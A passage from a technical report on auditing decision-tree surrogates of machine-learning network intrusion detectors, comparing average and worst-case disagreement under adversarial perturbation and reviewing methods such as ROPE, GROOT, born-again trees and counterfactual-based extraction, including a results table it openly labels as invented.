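The choice of disagreements affects how many rounds the loop needs. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) describes a bad case in which the detector flags exactly one of n possible inputs and each surrogate can also flag only one. If the search always returns the input that the surrogate wrongly flags, each round rules out only one guess, and the loop can take n − 1 rounds. But the two models also disagree on the input that the detector flags, and a search that picked between the two inputs at random would find that one after about two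 disagreements on average. In practice, the analyst should add a varied sample of disagreements that includes both hidden evasions and false weaknesses.

#### Knowing when to stop

The loop can end with a proof if a solver can show that no disagreement remains. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2025 method by Emine and colleagues that shrinks a tree ensemble. The method finds an input on which the small and original ensembles disagree, adds a constraint that rules out this disagreement, and repeats until no such input exists. It produces an ensemble rather than a single tree, but the same kind of loop would work for a surrogate tree.

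Two 2026 variants require agreement only on inputs that resemble the training data, and one further limits this to inputs on which the original ensemble is confident. These limits allow smaller models but are unsuitable for an audit against evasion. An altered flow may not resemble any recorded one, and an attacker who changes as little as possible will end up close to the detector's threshold, where its confidence is low. An analyst who wants to save effort should instead require agreement on the allowed sets.

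A tree that only has to agree with the detector on average needs no such proof. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives a theorem that if a learner can efficiently identify a class of models exactly by querying labels and asking for counterexamples, then random examples and label queries are enough for an average-case guarantee.

### Fitting the tree to the worst case

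Lakkaraju and colleagues put the worst case into the fitting objective. Their method, ROPE (robust post hoc explanations), looks for the explanation with the lowest error under the most damaging shift in the data. If the error is the rate of disagreement, the quantity to minimize is

max over δ in Δ of P[T(x + δ) ≠ f(x + δ)],

where Δ is the set of permitted shifts and each shift δ changes every flow by the same amounts. This can be intractable, so they minimize an upper bound:

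max over δ in Δ of P[T(x + δ) ≠ f(x + δ)] ≤ P[T(x + δ) ≠ f(x + δ) for some δ in Δ].

The left side applies one shift to all flows, while the right side allows a different shift for each flow. Suppose the tree flags flows of more than 40 packets and the detector flags flows of 48 or more. Half the attack flows have 50 packets, half have 60, and the attacker can remove up to 20 from each. Removing 5 packets from every flow makes the models disagree only on the 50-packet flows, and removing 15 makes them disagree only on the 60-packet flows. No single shift does both, so the left side is 50 percent. An attacker who chooses a shift for each flow can make the models disagree on all of them, so the right side is 100 percent.

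If A(x) consists of all the points x + δ, the right side is the worst-case disagreement. So Lakkaraju and colleagues minimize the bound an auditor needs, although they were mainly concerned with changes in a population. Their set Δ limits the change to each feature and the total change. Because the same limits apply to every flow, the set can't represent links between features.

#### The sampled version for rules

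ROPE uses gradients to find damaging shifts for explanations with adjustable weights, such as linear models. Rules have no gradient, so for them ROPE draws k random shifts and uses the most damaging one. Random search can easily miss a thin region where the rules and the model disagree.

ROPE also takes a shortcut by not checking whether a shifted flow still meets a rule's conditions. For each rule, it selects the flows that meet the conditions before any shift, and counts an error if the detector gives any shifted version a label other than the rule's. This can penalize a perfect copy of the detector. Suppose the detector labels flows of more than 40 packets "attack" and the rest "harmless", and the copy has one rule for each label. A flow with 45 packets meets the conditions of the "attack" rule. After it loses 10 packets, both the detector and the "harmless" rule label it "harmless", but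 ROPE counts an error against the "attack" rule.

The shortcut can also miss a real disagreement. Suppose the rules switch from attack to benign below 48 packets and the detector switches below 40. Cutting a 50-packet flow to 45 then produces a false weakness, because the rules label the flow benign while the detector still labels it an attack. The shortcut counts no error because it compares the detector's label for the shifted flow, f(x′), with the rules' label for the original, T(x). It therefore favors rules in places where the detector's label is stable over rules that follow its changes. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the shortcut because it gives their search a guaranteed approximation to the best rule set. An analyst fitting a tree can do without that guarantee and run the tree on each shifted flow, which takes little compute.

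#### Results on people's records

ROPE was tested on bail, school and health records. Each explanation of a neural network was fitted to one group of people, then tested on another from a different state, school district or county. The table gives fidelity on the original group and then on the new one. MUSE is an earlier method that fits rules to the training data alone.

| Explanation | Bail | School | Health |
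|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| combined LIME explanations | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

MUSE lost 21 to 23 percent of its fidelity, while the ROPE explanations lost 0 to 7 percent. ROPE's smaller loss is less impressive on the bail data, where a single ROPE rule set started 11 points below MUSE and finished only 2 points above it. The single rule set finished 12 points ahead on the school data and 8 points ahead on the health data. The ROPE versions with several rule sets had the highest fidelity throughout, but they are not comparable to a single tree because they use a different local explanation for each group of similar people.

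The results measure average fidelity on new groups of people, who were not chosen to make the explanation disagree with the model. We therefore don't know how much ROPE would reduce worst-case disagreement on network traffic.

### Trees that resist perturbation

Another approach is to fit a tree whose own labels are hard to change. GROOT, an algorithm by Vos and Verwer, builds a tree much as CART does, but it scores each split as if an attacker had already moved flows across the threshold in the most damaging way. Suppose there are 50 harmless flows and 50 attacks. The first split separates them perfectly, but every attack is close enough to the threshold for the attacker to move it across. The second puts five flows of each kind on the wrong side, but no attack can cross. CART chooses the first split because its impurity is 0, compared with 0.18 for the second. GROOT chooses the second because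 it scores the first at 0.5, since the attacker could move all the attacks in with the harmless flows, and still scores the second at 0.18.

Vos and Verwer compared GROOT with ordinary trees on 14 data sets, none of which contained network traffic. The attacker could change each feature by up to 0.1. Under attack, GROOT's accuracy averaged 0.77 and that of the ordinary trees averaged 0.56. On a data set of spam email, GROOT's accuracy was 0.87 and that of the ordinary trees was 0.34.

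A tree is accurate under attack if it keeps the correct label when someone alters the input, but a faithful surrogate must change its label whenever the detector does. If the detector gives two different labels within a flow's allowed set, a tree that gives one label throughout that set must disagree with it somewhere, so a faithful surrogate of a brittle detector must also be brittle.

Zaro's 1D-CNN is brittle. A surrogate that gives every permitted version of a flow the same label would disagree with it on at least one version of each flow for which SimBA found an evasion. Zaro's random forest is stable, and provably flags every permitted version of at least 98.8 percent of attack flows. If a robust surrogate does the same for 98 percent, its worst-case disagreement with the forest on attack flows is at most 3.2 percent. Robust fitting is therefore a good choice only when the detector itself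 is stable.

GROOT has a setting, ρ, for the share of attack flows that an attacker is expected to alter. Lowering ρ makes the whole tree more like an ordinary one, even though a detector may be stable for some flows and brittle for others. GROOT's limits on how far a flow can move are set per feature and are the same for every flow it allows to move. A version designed for surrogates could instead let each training flow move only as far as the detector's label for that flow stays the same.

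*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes the same tension for explanations in general. Explanations can become less faithful as they become less sensitive to changes in the input, and the least sensitive explanation is a constant, which explains nothing.

### Copying the detector exactly

If the detector is a random forest, the analyst can convert it into a single tree that gives the same label on every possible input, so an attacker can't find an input where the two disagree. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree. The forest's thresholds divide the feature space into cells, each with a single label. For a region of cells, the algorithm tries the possible splits, finds the smallest tree for each side, and stores the result for reuse. A region whose cells all have the same label becomes a leaf.

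They tested the algorithm on forests of ten trees with at most three levels each. The table gives the average number of leaves:

| Data set | Whole forest | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Exact tree, fewest levels | Fewest levels, after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTRU2 | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| FICO | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| Pima-Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 |
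| Breast-Cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |

Forests of similar size can yield trees with 12 leaves or 890, and only the smaller tree is easy to read. Extraction time grows exponentially with the number of features. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 23 minutes for Breast-Cancer, which has nine features, and a detector with 76 features and 100 trees of ten levels is much harder.

Vidal and colleagues also offer a faster version that keeps the guarantee but not the minimum size. It samples 1,000 cells in a region and splits the region if their labels differ. If the labels all match, a solver either proves that the region has only one label or finds a cell with a different one. The resulting trees had 20 percent more leaves on average, and the method took less than a minute on a data set with 50 features and more than 130,000 rows.

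The pruned trees in the last column are no longer guaranteed to agree with the forest. Pruning removes every split that has no training data on one side. This hardly changed test accuracy, with the largest change on Breast-Cancer, from 0.953 to 0.946. Vidal and colleagues call the removed regions inexpressive because they don't affect how ordinary data is classified, but an attacker may be able to reach them, as with the branches that Trustee prunes. For an audit, the analyst should remove a split only if it has a side that no permitted version of any recorded flow can reach. The smaller tree then still agrees with the forest on every permitted version of those flows.

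#### Building the tree from counterfactuals

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, build an exact copy from *counterfactuals*. An optimal counterfactual for an input is the closest input with a different label. Their algorithm starts with a box that covers the whole feature space and finds the optimal counterfactual for its center. It splits the box at the values that changed and repeats this in each part. When a box contains no counterfactual, the detector gives every input in it the same label, and the box becomes a leaf.

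If the reply is that no counterfactual exists, this proves that the model gives every input in the box the same label. The method can therefore be exact, unlike methods that only query labels. Khouna and colleagues present it as an attack, since a company that offers such explanations to its customers could be letting them reconstruct its model. In their experiments, a mixed-integer solver with access to the model supplied the counterfactuals.

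On COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, the algorithm needed an average of 74 to 148 queries to copy forests of 5 to 100 trees. The forests with 100 trees had about 6,900 nodes and took 130 queries. Their copies had at least 65 leaves on average, since each query either splits a box or completes a leaf. The query counts are low largely because this version of the data has only five features, three of them yes-or-no. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to (n/p)ᵖ for n thresholds spread over p features. With three thresholds per feature, this expression is about 59,000 for 10 features and 10¹⁹ for 40.

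An analyst can stop the algorithm early and still have a usable tree. Some leaves will be proven and the others will have provisional labels, so the analyst knows which predictions to check.

Neither method works for a typical neural network, because a tree would need infinitely many steps to follow a diagonal boundary exactly. *Supervised Feature Compression based on Counterfactual Analysis* (2022) suggests a use of counterfactuals that takes less computation and does not aim for an exact copy. The method computes them for many inputs and uses the values at which the label changed as thresholds for a small surrogate tree. In the packet-count example, the closest harmless version of a 50-packet attack has 47 packets, so the tree would split near 47, where the detector's label changes, instead of at the midpoint, 40. The tree carries no guarantee of fidelity.

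### Hardening the detector first

If a brittle detector can't have a surrogate that is both faithful and stable, the operator can make the detector more stable before extracting the tree. The usual method is adversarial training, which adds altered attacks to the detector's training data with their correct labels. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* argues that such retraining can make explanations both more faithful and less sensitive. It helps a surrogate tree because, if the detector and the tree agree on a flow and neither changes its label anywhere in the allowed set, they agree on the whole set. Adversarial training increases the number of flows for which the detector's label stays the same across the set, and robust fitting can do the same for the tree.

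Wu and colleagues followed this order with image networks. Their large hardened network labeled 67.3 percent of test images correctly under a strong set of attacks, and the smaller copy they trained from it reached 58.3 percent. These figures measure accuracy, not agreement. No one seems to have tested a hardened intrusion detector with a surrogate tree.

Hardening a detector against one kind of attack can also make it more vulnerable to others. Vos and Verwer report that this happened when earlier researchers hardened tree ensembles against attacks that change only a few features. The allowed set used for hardening should therefore match the one used in the audit.

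The operator must also deploy the hardened detector. If the old one keeps running, for instance because a vendor controls it, a tree extracted from the hardened version describes a detector that nobody is using.

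## Reporting average and worst-case disagreement

An analyst may have results from comparing a surrogate tree with its detector on recorded traffic, searching for flows on which the two disagree, and running a solver. The table shows a complete report of such results, with every number and detail invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | neural network, deployed version, fixed alert threshold |
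| Data | 10,000 flows recorded a week after the training data; no attack run appears in both sets |
| Tree | 24 leaves after pruning; all results are for the pruned tree |
| Flows the detector flags | 1,000 |
| Average disagreement, all flows | 60 of 10,000 (0.6%) |
| Average disagreement, flagged flows | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Average disagreement, other flows | 10 of 9,000 (0.11%) |
| Allowed set | 20 features the sender controls, each changed by up to 0.1 of its range; counts stay whole; server replies fixed |
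| Search | threshold crossing and joint search, up to 2,000 queries per flow; found 46 of 50 planted disagreements |
| Solver | 10 minutes per flow |
| Flagged flows with a reachable disagreement | 420, of which 330 include a hidden evasion |
| Flagged flows with disagreement ruled out | 310 |
| Flagged flows left undecided | 270 |
| Worst-case disagreement, flagged flows | 42% to 69% |
| Examples | 20 altered flows, with both models' labels |

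### Reading the results

The overall disagreement rate of 0.6 percent is a weighted average of 5 percent on a tenth of the flows and 0.11 percent on the rest. Fidelity is therefore 99.4 percent, but the tree fails to reproduce one alert in twenty.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for what two models would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each model kept its share of alerts but assigned them independently. *Detecting and Isolating Adversarial Attacks Using Characteristics of the Surrogate Model Framework* (2023), which uses surrogates to monitor models of tabular data, asks for a kappa above 0.9. In the invented report, the tree flags 960 flows, so pₑ is 0.823 and κ is 0.97. The tree passes easily, although an attacker could separate it from the detector on at least 42 percent of flagged flows. Kappa adjusts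 for the rarity of alerts but is still computed on unaltered traffic.

The worst-case lines cover only flagged flows because an attacker has no need to disguise a flow that the detector already passes. If true labels are available, the analyst should also leave out false alarms. The models disagree on 50 of the 420 flows before any change, so the attacker has to alter the other 370. Counting all 270 undecided flows as disagreements gives the upper limit of 69 percent. The same findings would give a range of 4.3 to 7.0 percent over all 10,000 flows, with the unflagged ones left unaltered, so the report has to state which flows the percentages cover.

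In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) argues that reporting detection performance and evasion rates separately can hide trade-offs, and combines them in a "Robustness Index". Burger keeps fidelity, the validity of altered inputs and the stability of explanations as separate diagnostics. Separate results are better for a surrogate tree, because a tree with low average disagreement and high worst-case disagreement could get the same combined score as one with the opposite pattern, even though the two would suit different uses.

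### Several budgets

The range of 42 to 69 percent applies to one budget. Results for several budgets let readers choose the one they find realistic:

| Budget | Disagreement found | Ruled out | Undecided | Worst-case disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 160 | 720 | 120 | 16% to 28% |
| 0.1 | 420 | 310 | 270 | 42% to 69% |
| 0.2 | 700 | 90 | 210 | 70% to 91% |

At a budget of 0, the allowed set contains only the recorded flow, so the worst-case disagreement equals the average disagreement on flagged flows. A larger budget only adds inputs, so the true worst-case disagreement can't fall as the budget grows. If a published lower limit falls, the search missed disagreements at the larger budget. The analyst can prevent this by counting any disagreement found at 0.05 at 0.1 as well. Similarly, a proof of agreement at 0.2 also covers 0.1.

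In this example, the range is widest at a budget of 0.1, because the solver resolves most flows at smaller budgets and the search finds a disagreement for most flows at larger ones.

### Sampling error

So far, the limits describe only the 1,000 flagged flows in the test. To cover the wider traffic they came from, the analyst lowers the bottom limit and raises the top one by 1.96 standard errors:

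0.42 − 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 1,000) ≈ 0.39

0.69 + 1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 1,000) ≈ 0.72

The range becomes 39 to 72 percent, with at least 95 percent confidence. Testing more flows would shrink the three points added at each end, but narrowing the remaining 27 points requires a better search or more solver time.

Like the earlier 3/n rule, the formula assumes independent flows. If the 1,000 flows came from 40 equally long runs of attack tools, and all flows in a run gave the same result, the effective sample would be 40 and the range would be about 27 to 83 percent. The analyst can account for this dependence with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing whole runs at random, with replacement, and recomputing both limits each time. Burger does something similar for local explanations by resampling the points being explained, each with thousands of test inputs around it.

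The grouping can matter a great deal. In *AMDS*, a study of a defense system for intrusion detectors, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) report an accuracy of 85.0 percent on 5,500 flows, with a 95 percent bootstrap interval of 74.1 to 92.5 percent. If the flows were independent, sampling error alone would be about one point in each direction. They attribute the interval's width to differences among attack types.

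### What a missing item can hide

Li and colleagues report dividing the recordings for *Genos* at random by flow, with 40 percent for training, 30 percent for validation and 30 percent for testing. Readers can therefore see that similar harmless flows from the same session may be in both the training and test sets. Without this information, they might assume that the fidelity score came from sessions not used in training.

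The sample code in the Trustee documentation prints the fidelity of the full tree, not the pruned one. An analyst who copies the code and publishes the pruned tree could easily report the full tree's fidelity beside it.

**Allowed set.** A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without knowing which features it covers and how they are scaled. Olukola and Rahimi scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and used a budget of 0.02 on two data sets. An ordinary ensemble of classifiers had an accuracy of 80.7 percent on the data set with 77 features and 52.9 percent on the one with 190. They attribute the gap to the number of features, and estimate that the same budget was about √(190/77), or 1.57, times as strong on the data set with more features. Their 0.02 is also measured in standard deviations, while the 0.1 in the invented report is a fraction of a feature's range, so the two budgets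 are not directly comparable.

Stating the search method, the number of queries and the result on planted disagreements lets readers judge how much disagreement the search may have missed. For example, if the analyst had tried only random noise and made the models disagree on 60 flagged flows, the analyst would have reported 6 percent disagreement under perturbation, one-seventh of the 42 percent found by the stronger search.

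If the analyst drops the 270 undecided flows without saying so, worst-case disagreement appears to be 420/730, or 58 percent. This figure is neither a lower nor an upper limit, and the undecided flows are unlikely to resemble the others because neither the search nor the solver could resolve them. Counting them as agreements would give 42 percent, which readers could mistake for the true rate.

Wei and colleagues consider the inputs that produce the largest gap between two models as important in practice as the size of the gap. Reporting these inputs also lets readers check whether the altered flows could exist. Suppose a reader notices an impossible flow, and a check shows that the search found only impossible altered versions of 200 of the 420 flows. The lower limit then drops to 22 percent, but the upper limit stays at 69 percent because those 200 flows are now undecided.

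### The case for reporting only the average

Average disagreement measures how often the tree and the detector differ on the traffic the detector receives. Anyone with the data and both models can reproduce it without guessing what attackers can do. Worst-case disagreement depends on a set of allowed perturbations that experts may dispute, and with a large enough budget it can approach 100 percent even for a useful tree. An analyst working through today's alerts may reasonably care more that the tree reproduces 95 of every 100 than about the worst case.

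But the average predicts future agreement only if future flows resemble the test flows. Minimally altered attacks tend to lie near the detector's threshold, where a test set may contain few flows.

*AtomEx* (2026), which copies image classifiers with simple scorecards, shows how an average can hide disagreement near the decision threshold. The scorecards agreed with the classifier on 99 percent of a test set. Agreement was 99 to 100 percent on images that the classifier rejected by a wide margin, which made up most of the test set. On rejected images closer to the threshold, it was 51 percent for one of the two image classes examined and 80 percent for the other. These two rates come from only 18 images, so they are uncertain and barely affected the average.

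Average disagreement is the right measure for harmless traffic, since ordinary users have no reason to alter their flows to evade the detector. For attack traffic, a report needs both the average and the worst case.

### A tree for reading, or for a network switch

An analyst who reads the tree to learn how the detector can be evaded should look first at hidden evasions. In the invented report, an attacker can produce one from at least 330 of the 1,000 flagged flows. The report would be more useful if it broke this number down by leaf, as Wei and colleagues do for the largest gap between two models. If hidden evasions are possible for at most 3 percent of the flows in one "attack" leaf and at least 80 percent in another, the analyst can rely on the first leaf's rule but should query the detector before trusting the second's.

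When a tree replaces the detector, the tree's own errors matter more than its fidelity. Li and colleagues evaluated *Genos*, their system for running extracted rules in a network switch, on true labels as well as fidelity. On the TON-IoT data set, its rules caught every attack in the test and passed about 98.1 percent of harmless flows on average. At that rate, a switch handling a million harmless flows a day would raise about 19,000 false alarms daily.

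The rules were probably right in some of the cases where they disagreed with the detector. Li and colleagues report an overall fidelity of 97.79 percent and a detection accuracy of 98.80 percent. If both are percentages of the same flows, the rules differed from the detector on 2.21 percent of flows but were wrong on only 1.20 percent. With two possible labels, one model must be right whenever they differ, so the rules were right and the detector was wrong on at least 1.01 percent of flows, which fidelity counts as failures.

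When the tree replaces the detector, the worst-case number to report is the share of attack flows that an attacker can alter so that the tree labels them harmless. This is easier to compute than worst-case disagreement because the analyst only has to check whether any "harmless" leaf contains an allowed version of the flow. The test should use features as the switch computes them, since they may differ from those computed in a laboratory. For example, the *Genos* switch approximates squares and cuts off long flows after a fixed number of packets.

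### Disagreement as an alarm

An operator can also run the tree beside the detector and raise an alarm when the two disagree. A hidden evasion, which misleads someone reading the tree, is then useful because it reveals the attack. The operator needs to know two rates:

- *False alarms*: how often the tree flags a harmless flow that the detector passes.
- *Joint evasion*: the share of attack flows that an attacker can alter until both models label them harmless.

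In the invented report, the tree flags 10 of the 9,000 flows that the detector passes. If those 10 flows are harmless, a network with a million similar flows a day would get about 1,000 extra false alarms. The other 50 disagreements add no alarms, since the detector has already raised an alert. Joint evasion, where an attack gets past both models, needs its own search because worst-case disagreement doesn't determine it. In the earlier packet-count example, cutting a 50-packet attack to 45 packets sets off the alarm, but cutting it to 35 evades both models.

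Earlier work has also compared two models. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* feeds the outputs of two image classifiers to a third model, which recognized altered images with more than 90 percent accuracy even when it had not been trained on that kind of attack.

Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, tested the idea with surrogates. They trained simple models, including decision trees, to copy an image network, then flagged images on which the surrogates and the network gave different labels. They also tested an attacker who tried to fool the network and the surrogates together. The detection rates cover only altered images that fooled the network:

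| Images | False alarms | Detection, network targeted | Detection, both targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.5% | 91.4% | 74.3% |
| clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 6.5% | 88.9% | not tested |
| color photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4.1% | 75.5% | 69.3% |

Detection was much lower in some cases than on average. On the photographs, the alarm caught only 20 to 56 percent of images altered by PGD, depending on the budget. A second alarm compared the models' class probabilities instead of their labels, and its detection rate on the digits fell from 92.0 to 16.8 percent when the attacker targeted both models. But evading the label comparison took the attacker an average of 425 queries per digit instead of 51.

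The attacker in this test had full knowledge of the network but no access to the fitted surrogates, and had to train substitutes on similar data. An attacker with the real surrogates would probably do better. An operator who publishes a tree gives attackers that access, and anyone who can query the detector can extract a similar tree. The surrogates chosen for the label comparison were pairs of other models, such as nearest neighbors with logistic regression, so the results are weak evidence about a single tree.

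If a tree raises an alarm by disagreeing with the detector, high fidelity can make it less useful, because a perfect copy never disagrees. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports an attack on the best of many decision trees with nearly the same accuracy. Trees whose labels differed more from the attacked tree's on ordinary data tended to label more of the altered inputs correctly. Feldsar and colleagues also found that the surrogates that copied the network best were not always the best at detecting attacks.

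The evidence from intrusion detection is less encouraging. Alatawi altered attacks to fool one neural network, tested them on other detectors, and reports an average success rate of 41 percent before adding a new defense. An attack that fools both the detector and the tree produces no disagreement, so it raises no alarm. Olukola and Rahimi combined disagreement among six classifiers with two other warning signs, because none of the three was reliable alone. They set the alarm to flag about 10 percent of unaltered flows. It flagged only 5.0 and 3.1 percent of flows from two attacks designed to avoid it, and 2.4 percent of those altered by ordinary FGSM. The full system still labeled at least 94 percent of flows correctly in these three tests, but a simple vote among the six classifiers did slightly better.

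Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason to doubt strong results for such alarms. Suppose a flow doesn't set off the alarm, and every altered version within distance ε of it either gets the correct label or does set off the alarm. If an attacker moves the flow by at most ε/2, the defender can search within ε/2 of the altered version for an input that raises no alarm. The search can succeed because the original flow is one such input. Any input it finds is at most ε from the original, so its label is correct. This procedure turns the alarm into a classifier that resists every change up to ε/2, although the search may be too slow to use.

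Tramèr applied this test to 14 published defenses and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. The argument relies on distances that are the same in both directions, so it doesn't carry over directly to an attacker who can add padding but not remove it. Still, if a tree and a brittle detector together appear to stop every altered attack, the operator should suspect that the search for joint evasions was too weak before trusting the alarm.
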